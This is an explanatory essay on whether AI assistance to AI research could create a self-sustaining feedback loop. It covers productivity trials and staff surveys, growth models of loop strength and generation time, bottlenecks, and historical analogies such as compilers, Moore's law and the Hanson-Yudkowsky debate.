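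Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing, and the amount of computing used for research. They then looked at how computing per worker changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

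This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing. But companies were also training larger models during those years, and results from a small network may not carry over to a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

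The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell steeply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies bought far more computing per worker as it got cheaper, which makes computing look like an easy substitute for labor. They also spent a growing share of their money on large experiments even as each one became more expensive, which makes those experiments look hard to replace with labor.

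The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They also had to guess some wages and the types of chip that companies used. Their result does not rule out any of the table's three columns.

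Extra researchers or AI agents can also make each other less productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* assumes that people working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Its model also treats the tasks within research as poor substitutes for one another, much as Jones does, but leaves out experiment compute as a bottleneck.

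### What trials and output counts show

The calculation depends on how much AI speeds up people's work, and a randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure this. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task. Those with AI features finished in about 21% less time, although the margin of error was large. The trial covered only one task, using the tools of summer 2024.

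In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing on open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

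The trial tested early-2025 tools, so its measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It still gives a reason to doubt self-reports of time saved, because the developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published results in February that suggested a speedup. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (a task speedup of 1.22x), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (1.04x). The ranges around both estimates include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

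METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours without it. Such tasks would have shown the largest gains, so leaving them out lowers the average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

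METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed developers up, but that METR can no longer measure the effect by this method. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

Companies can instead count what their employees produce before and after they adopt AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

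The company reached its goal, with developers going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 2.09x. But some of this growth might have happened without AI. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI increased output 1.46x. Two stricter methods give only about 1.14x and 1.18x, with weak statistical support, though they think these figures understate an effect that builds up over time.

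Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. The gain was much larger in code started since 2022 than in older code, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours did not explain most of the gain either. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

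As Amdahl's law would predict, trouble appeared in human review, which AI had not sped up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped by relying less on human review and more on automated review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

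The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. If the company had kept its old standard of human review, it would have needed more reviewers or merged fewer changes. Its 1.46x gain therefore came partly from AI coding and partly from a decision to give each change less human attention.

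The company's developers also built software for business customers rather than doing AI research, and they did not have to wait for a training run to learn whether an idea worked. A similar coding gain at an AI laboratory would still have to be converted from a gain in labour to a gain in research effort, which is the second calculation.

### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can reach people who would never agree to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked them about *speed*, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and *value*, meaning how much more useful their work had become.

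The median answer on speed was 3x. On value, METR asked three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. In one, METR asked how many months a person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which is close to asking for a labour speedup. In another, it asked how many copies of that person, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

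If labour's share is one-third, labour speedups of 1.4x to 2x would raise research effort by a factor of 1.12 to 1.26. With Redwood Research's exponent, the factor would be 1.20 to 1.46. Both ranges are well below the 3x that the same people reported for speed.

Respondents may still have overstated the value. They put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, around the time METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. They estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x a year later. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had learned from its trials to distrust their impressions, but their work may also differ from other people's. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

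The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR also recruited through its own networks. The survey is useful mainly because, unlike most surveys, it separates speed from value.

Anthropic's staff do the kind of work that matters here. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 employees estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% (about 2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x). With so few people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one employee answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean to about 2.2x.

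Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the March poll of 130 staff had a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean reduces the influence of very high answers. According to METR, the poll took place on Slack. The rise from 2.5x to 4x may reflect a better model, but the two surveys reached different numbers of people and used different averages, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

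METR suspects that Anthropic's employees counted Cadillac tasks, which would make their answers higher than the true labour speedup. Favaro and Clark describe the answers as limited to projects that people would have worked on anyway. That limit should reduce the problem, though people answering quickly on Slack may not have kept it in mind.

### Whether 4x can be a labour speedup

Redwood Research objects to taking Anthropic's 4x figure at face value. If it were a labour speedup, technical staff working without AI would have to code, think, write and hold meetings four times as fast to get as much done as they do with it.

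Under Amdahl's law, to make someone's whole job four times as fast, AI would have to remove three quarters of the work entirely or make five sixths of it ten times as fast. Anthropic's other evidence does not suggest anything so broad. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The weaknesses they listed included managing week-long tasks with unclear goals, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking results. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found the contributions real but smaller than first thought.

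Redwood Research estimates Anthropic's labour speedup at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It calls this a low-confidence guess and has no measurements from inside Anthropic to support it.

Redwood Research calculates that a labour speedup of 4x multiplies research effort by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. It attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which the speedup does not affect. Two thirds of 2.15 plus one third gives a progress speedup of about 1.75x. By the same calculation, a labour speedup of 1.55x gives a progress speedup of only 1.18x. An outsider who doesn't know what the employees meant by 4x therefore doesn't know whether AI makes progress at Anthropic about a fifth faster or three quarters faster. Redwood Research writes that if it came to believe the labour speedup was truly 4x, it would cut its median estimate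 of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much a gain in labour productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic accepts its employees' figure of a 4x productivity gain as consistent with its experience of the model, but puts the resulting progress speedup below 2x because promising ideas still need large tests. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x, about ten times the one it sees. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about 5x would be enough. Under its formula, a 30x labour speedup would make progress 4.7 times as fast, though 30x is about the highest speedup for which it trusts the formula.

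This looks like the same unresolved question about substitution. If extra labour is a poor substitute for computing, as in the left-hand column of the table, even a 100x labour speedup achieves little, and Anthropic's figure is easy to understand. Redwood Research assumes something close to constant shares. But it also raises another explanation, that the 4x may be a loose impression of usefulness rather than a labour speedup, in which case a survey answer of 40x could correspond to a much smaller real gain. Without the model behind Anthropic's estimate, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

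Better surveys could settle part of the dispute. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish the exact question, say how long people spent answering it, and give its own estimate using a precise definition. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the different definitions than from a representative sample, and would prefer that an outside organisation ask them. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gain less generously than those who enjoy the tools.

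A stronger test would be to take AI away from some workers. METR suggests asking workers how much they would need to be paid to lose AI for a month, then actually removing it with some probability, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. In METR's own survey, which asked the question only hypothetically, the median worker would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep access. METR treats that figure as weak evidence because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. An AI company could offer its managers a similar choice between a month of their team's AI access and extra staff.

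## When a research gain feeds on itself

Whether a labour speedup leads to further gains depends on how strongly algorithms, AI capability and research effort respond to one another. A laboratory could not tell from the speedup alone, even if it knew the speedup exactly. Economists measure such a response by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The exponents in the formula for research effort, such as the one third for labour, are elasticities.

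### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Cunningham and colleagues base their model of the feedback loop on a 1995 equation by the growth economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who modelled a laboratory's budget). They apply it to *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with half the computing, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

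With *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *E* for research effort and *c* for a constant, the equation is

improvement in *A* per year = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

The exponent λ is the elasticity of improvements with respect to research effort. It equals 1 if doubling the effort doubles the improvements found in a year, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the left side into a growth rate and the right side into *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β. So if β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as algorithms get better.

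The easiest case to follow is λ = β = 1. Then *A* drops out of the right-hand side, and a constant research effort adds the same amount every year. Algorithmic efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, which is growth of 100%, then 50%, then 33%. Researchers find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

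To keep algorithmic efficiency *A* growing steadily, a company has to keep increasing its research effort *E*. If both grow at constant rates, the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times that of *E*. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the *return to research*. An economist can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. If the return is 1, tripling research effort every year triples algorithmic efficiency every year.

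### What a tool from outside the loop does

Suppose a company is in that position, with λ = β = 1 and everything tripling yearly. It then gets a better compiler, which permanently multiplies its research effort by 1.5. At first its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. But its researchers soon use up ideas they would otherwise have found later, and the next ones are harder to find. The progress speedup falls to 1.13x after a year and 1.04x after two. These figures, like the other worked numbers in this section, are calculated from the model using assumed values, not measured.

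The company keeps doing 1.5 times as much research as it would have without the compiler, and its algorithms end up about 1.5 times as efficient. With efficiency tripling every year, that puts the company about four and a half months ahead. It keeps this lead, but the efficiency of its algorithms eventually goes back to growing at its earlier rate.

A tool that keeps improving makes research effort grow faster, so algorithmic efficiency also grows faster for as long as the tool improves. To sustain a 1.5x speedup in progress, the tool would have to multiply research effort by about another 1.7 every year, reaching about 3x after two years and 9x after four. Chips have behaved somewhat like this, since each generation of GPUs was faster than the last. If chips stopped improving, their contribution to growth would fade like the compiler's.

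### Closing the loop

An AI assistant is a tool that keeps improving, partly through the research it assists. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a feedback loop to the Jones equation. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises research effort, and the added effort produces still better algorithms.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and this makes the company's AI 2% more capable. Suppose also that each 1% of capability adds 0.25% to research effort, so research effort rises by 0.5%. If the return to research is 1, this extra effort will in time raise algorithmic efficiency by a further 0.5%. The first 1% has brought back half of itself, so the loop strength is 0.5. In general,

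loop strength = (return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency).

Progress is self-sustaining if this product exceeds 1. The product doesn't depend on the scale researchers use to measure capability. If the same improvement were 4% instead of 2% on a different scale, each 1% on that scale would add only half as much to research effort.

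The formula also covers the extreme case in which AI does all the research. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If chips for experiments never run short, research effort doubles too, so the last two elasticities multiply to 1 and loop strength equals the return to research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional model. In it, progress explodes if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. Epoch AI objects that there may be a limit to how much researchers can do in parallel. For example, a million AI researchers who all have to wait for the same result achieve little more than a thousand would.

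When the loop strength is below 1, the returning gains add up to a fixed total. At a strength of 0.5, a 10% gain approaches 20% (adding the percentages without compounding them). At 1.2, the same gain reaches about 74% after five rounds and 260% after ten, and it keeps growing without limit. The difference is hard to see in the early rounds. After two rounds, the total is 19% at a strength of 0.9 and 22% at 1.2, even though the weaker loop's total can never exceed 100%.

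### How strong a loop a lasting 1.5x or 2x implies

The same reasoning applies to growth. Let *g* be the growth rate that algorithmic efficiency would have if no AI took part in research, so that all growth came from hiring more people and buying more chips. Let *k* be the loop strength, and assume that it stays constant. Once AI takes part, the total growth rate *G* has two sources. People and chips still contribute *g*, and the loop returns *k* times whatever the total is. So *G* = *g* + *kG*, which gives

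*G* = *g* / (1 − *k*).

A loop of constant strength *k* below 1 therefore multiplies long-run algorithmic growth by 1/(1 − *k*). A lasting speedup of 1.5x needs a loop strength of one third. A lasting 2x, where algorithmic efficiency doubles twice in the time it used to take to double once, needs one half. A loop strength of 0.9 would give 10x. None of these loops is self-sustaining, because each only multiplies growth that comes from outside the loop. If the company stopped adding people and chips, *g* would fall to zero, and *G* would then fall to zero too.

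The table shows how the speedup in algorithmic progress would change over time under the same assumptions as before. Each AI loop runs from the start, and every improvement helps researchers immediately.

| Source of the gain | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off 1.5x gain in research effort | 1.50x | 1.13x | 1.04x | 1.01x | 1x |
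| Outside tool that adds another 1.7x every year | 1.00x | 1.37x | 1.47x | 1.49x | 1.5x while the tool improves |
| Loop strength of one third | 1.00x | 1.29x | 1.42x | 1.47x | 1.5x |
| Loop strength of one half | 1.00x | 1.50x | 1.80x | 1.93x | 2x |
| Loop strength of 1.2 | 1.00x | 5.00x | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

A company with a 1.5x progress speedup could be on the first day of a one-off gain, a year into a loop of strength one half, or several years into a loop of strength one third. In the last row, the equation gives an infinite rate of progress after about 20 months. No laboratory could reach that rate. The result comes partly from the assumption that improvements help immediately.

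These speedups require a lower loop strength when *training compute*, the computing used to train the final model, is also growing. Bigger training runs make AI more capable, which speeds up work on algorithms. If training compute grows as fast as algorithmic efficiency would have grown without AI, a loop strength of 0.2 is enough for a 1.5x speedup, and one third is enough for 2x. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, if algorithmic efficiency would have tripled each year without AI, the required loop strengths fall to about 0.17 and 0.3.

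This lower requirement applies only to progress in algorithms. If progress also includes gains from bigger training runs, a 1.5x speedup again requires a loop strength of one third, and a 2x speedup requires one half. In the example with a loop strength of 0.2, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast but training compute grows at the same rate as before, so overall progress speeds up by only 1.25x. If a developer reports a progress speedup without saying which kind it means, the strength of its loop is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

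### Fast progress and strong feedback

Those calculations start from a speedup that someone has already attributed to AI. An outsider usually sees only how fast models improve, which is much weaker evidence. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses the loop with a *reproduction number*, like the one that tells epidemiologists whether each case of a disease leads to more than one new case:

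reproduction number = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is the amount by which better AI would raise research productivity if there were no obstacles, and χ is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, integration and training and reaches the next model. σ is the rate at which research gets harder, and is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, which is also written σ. When the reproduction number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the elasticities are constant, the reproduction number equals loop strength.

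The fraction χ depends on the whole organisation as well as on its AI. It can be high in a laboratory whose staff check every AI contribution, if they check quickly and well, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of the output fails when tested. Overloaded reviewers, like those at the software company that He and colleagues studied, lower χ.

The formula does not include the ordinary pace of research. A company that doubles its staff and chips gets improvements sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel. He concludes that rapid growth in capability is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that gains amplify themselves. Investment can produce rapid progress even when the reproduction number is well below 1, and when the number is just above 1, gains grow so slowly at first that they look like ordinary progress. Extra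 computing can still raise the number indirectly, for example by removing an obstacle that was keeping χ low.

A feedback loop can also matter a great deal without becoming self-sustaining. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback cuts the time to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74. The scenarios use illustrative values, so the dates mean little, but the effect does not depend on them. The same effect lets a loop of strength one half double the rate of growth.

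Burtsev points out that measuring the loop inside a single company can understate its strength. Suppose a 10% gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further 7% gain there and, through published papers, shared software and departing staff, a 4% gain at the other. Each laboratory would measure a loop strength of 0.7 and conclude that its gains die away. But the 10% gain has led to further gains totalling 11% across the two laboratories, so their combined gains grow.

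### How long one round takes

Better AI doesn't help researchers until someone has trained, tested and released it. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast a gain can grow, however many people and chips a company has. His main scenarios use a delay of six months. With that delay, a gain takes at least about 1.9 years to double if the reproduction number is 1.2, and at least six months if it is 2.

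The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the delay determines whether a singularity is possible at all. He uses "singularity" to mean growth that approaches infinity at a definite date, as in the last row of the table. He calls the time one round of the loop takes the *generation time*. If it can never fall below some minimum above zero, a company can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

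A singularity requires the rounds to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI does the work that keeps computers getting faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. But if the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they would keep getting shorter, yet their total length would have no limit and there would be no singularity.

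Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but improving the way companies train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened generation times, settle at a much faster but steady rate once AI could shorten them no further, and finally level off.

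This weakens the case for an infinite explosion more than the case for concern about speed. Ord stresses that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity. His argument also implies that measuring the loop over one stretch of progress can't settle whether growth eventually explodes, because that depends on the whole course of the process, including parts nobody has observed. A loop strength above 1 over that stretch is still some evidence that an explosion is under way, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

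### Why a strong loop may weaken

The loop's strength is the product of its parts, so it falls when any of them falls. A shortage of compute for experiments would mean that better AI increases research effort less, depending on how well extra labour can replace compute. Better algorithms would also improve AI capabilities less if good training data were scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both shortages among the factors that may slow software progress.

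Human work can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI taking on a larger share of research tasks (capability) from AI doing more work per chip on tasks it can already perform (efficiency). In its model, neither is enough alone. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour multiplies research by at most about six, on the paper's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do every task but the company's chips supply only as much labour as its human staff, research doubles. With fixed staff and chips, acceleration sustains itself only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, and the slower one determines how fast research accelerates.

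In that model, people always keep some share of research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough. How fast AI takes over tasks therefore matters more there than whether it has taken over all of them. But the model doesn't include limits on compute for experiments or training, and a compute shortage might still stop an acceleration that the model allows.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause a *growth spurt*, an acceleration that soon ends. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing to a tenth lowers the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to a tenth again removes only 4.5 more units. At the start, a 1% reduction in the improved step lowered the total by 0.5%,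 but once the total is 55 units, it lowers it by less than 0.1%. A loop that began with a strength of 1.2 would then have a strength of about 0.2.

A ceiling on the improved step has a similar effect. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of what a chip can do, research can't make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where people can check results easily, as when it makes models cheaper to run, and less with the basic design of models. A laboratory could therefore see a strong feedback loop in the work where AI looks most impressive, but the loop would weaken as that work ran out.

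Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion for research as a whole. As researchers near the limit of what a given approach to AI can do, each further improvement gets so much harder that the reproduction number falls towards zero. A new kind of model or training method can move the limit outward and start another period of amplification, so progress could come in several bursts, with ordinary growth in between.

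Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. The loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that these might improve rapidly while AI got better at most other work no faster than before. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy.

### Loops through revenue and hardware

The supply of chips, treated so far as coming from outside the loop, can also be part of it. Better AI brings in customers and investors, and a company can use their money to buy more chips and train still better AI. This loop doesn't require progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it already operates within individual companies.

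Loops of this kind add to the research loop. If a gain in capability led to further gains 0.6 times as large through research and 0.5 times as large through revenue and bigger training runs, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even if its research loop stayed well below 1. This would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense, which requires staff and computing to stay fixed, but the distinction might not matter to the company's competitors.

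GPUs were part of a loop like this too. Better chips attracted more buyers, whose money helped pay for the next generation. With AI, several loops could run at once and strengthen one another.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware. Progress in one sector raises productivity in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops overcomes the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The result assumes that AI does all of the software research, which is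 far from an assistant that makes it 1.5 times as fast. Ord's objection also applies to the word "singularity", since he discusses this model as one that treats feedback as continuous, with no minimum time for each round.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives rough odds in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They are informed judgement, since Forethought describes its explanations as qualitative, and they also assume that AI has already automated AI research.

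The loops that Forethought considers most likely to work are also slow. New chip designs take time to reach production, and a company that wants more chips may have to wait for factories, data centres and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their estimate of the feedback partly because of these delays. The economic loops also depend on money that has so far come largely from investors, who invest based on what they expect AI to earn. If those expectations fell, the loop through revenue could weaken even while the models kept improving.

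## Whether AI assistance differs in kind from earlier tools

AI is not the first tool that helps engineers build its own successor. Compilers and chips do too, and neither led to runaway progress.

### Tools that helped build their successors

A compiler is a program, so its developers can use it to compile its own source code. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 20% faster, and build the new version with the old compiler. The new version produces faster programs but runs no faster itself, because the old compiler built it. If they then use the new version to compile its own source code, the resulting compiler runs 20% faster too. Repeating this step gives no further speedup, because applying the same optimisations to the same source code produces the same program.

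A faster compiler produces a one-time gain because each further gain requires a new idea, which the compiler doesn't supply. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to buying one bond and spending the interest, which raises the buyer's income only once, whereas putting the interest into more bonds would keep raising it.

Chip design is a better example of a loop that keeps running. Each generation of chips runs better design software, which engineers use to lay out and test the next generation. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.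 If better computers had made chip engineers productive enough for the loop to sustain itself, companies could have kept up the pace without adding so many researchers.

The feedback loop in which better computers sped up chip research was weak even though chip research was productive. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors, which took about ten years. By this rough calculation, the loop would have sustained itself if computers ten years more advanced had let chip engineers do twice as much research.

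Yudkowsky considered almost exactly that case when he imagined giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years in the future, without the knowledge behind them. He guessed that chips would then double in 17 months instead of 18, an improvement of about 6%, while the loop would have needed 100% to sustain itself. With computers from ten years in the past, he guessed 19 months. He acknowledged that he had never worked at Intel, but his guess would have to be very far off for the loop to sustain itself.

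A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on the computers of 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and hardly notice the cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Even if the reader was right, a tool can be indispensable without producing strong feedback. Chip engineers might be unable to work without design software and still gain little from software that runs ten times as fast. A 2x speedup over working without AI is limited evidence for the same reason, because the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a better assistant would help researchers, and the speedup only measures how much they would lose without one.

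Yudkowsky then changed one assumption by supposing that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them think and work 64 times as fast, and the next generation would arrive that much sooner. He did not offer this as a forecast. The example distinguishes computers that serve the engineers from computers that do the engineers' thinking, and that thinking was the scarce input. An AI assistant that does part of the thinking falls somewhere between the two.

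### The argument over Engelbart

Yudkowsky wrote that post in late 2008, during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very rapidly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that collects tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thinks such bursts of mutual improvement are common and usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

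The closest real case he knew was that of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had recognised early that computers were unusually good at improving one another, and he had skilled people and years to work on the idea. Yet the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

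Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone who doubts UberTool should believe that a small team of AI systems could improve itself and take over the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart expected word processing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments. The same would be true of a researcher designing the next tool. Yudkowsky added that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1% of the improvements it depends on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%.

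Hanson's example is good evidence that one team can't easily advance faster than the rest of the world. It is weaker evidence against mutual improvement, because other people later built the tools Engelbart had demonstrated and used them to build more. Hanson's explanation could even favour AI. If progress takes thousands of small insights, a tool that can find them supplies what Engelbart's team was short of. Unlike the mouse, such a tool could also suggest improvements to itself.

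Yudkowsky's position goes much further than his reply about Engelbart. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he argued that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself. He thought it was extremely unlikely to produce anything like the steady progress of human history.

If staff and chips stay fixed, few feedback loops would produce progress that looks steady for long, because their strength would have to be close to 1. But AI laboratories keep hiring people and buying chips, so even a loop with a strength well below 1 can contribute a large share of their progress while that progress looks ordinary for years.

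Hanson made a related objection in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, writing that several causes of growth can strengthen one another without making growth accelerate. He also complained that Yudkowsky's equations left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. Cunningham and colleagues use a model that includes one such element, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Their model supports Hanson's claim that mutual reinforcement need not accelerate growth, but it also allows Yudkowsky's explosion if AI takes over enough of the scarce work.

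### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish three types of invention by how long their benefits last. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread through workplaces, but the gains stopped growing once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo raised productivity for longer because it kept improving and because factory owners, no longer tied to belt-driven machinery, found better ways to arrange their factories. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient.

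Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and so do GPUs. GPUs kept improving, as the dynamo did. A $349 Nvidia card could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 card could perform 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell nearly 60-fold. They resemble the microscope because they made AI research more efficient. A deep-learning framework is more like a light bulb for each laboratory that adopts it, since most of the benefit comes when people stop writing the code themselves.

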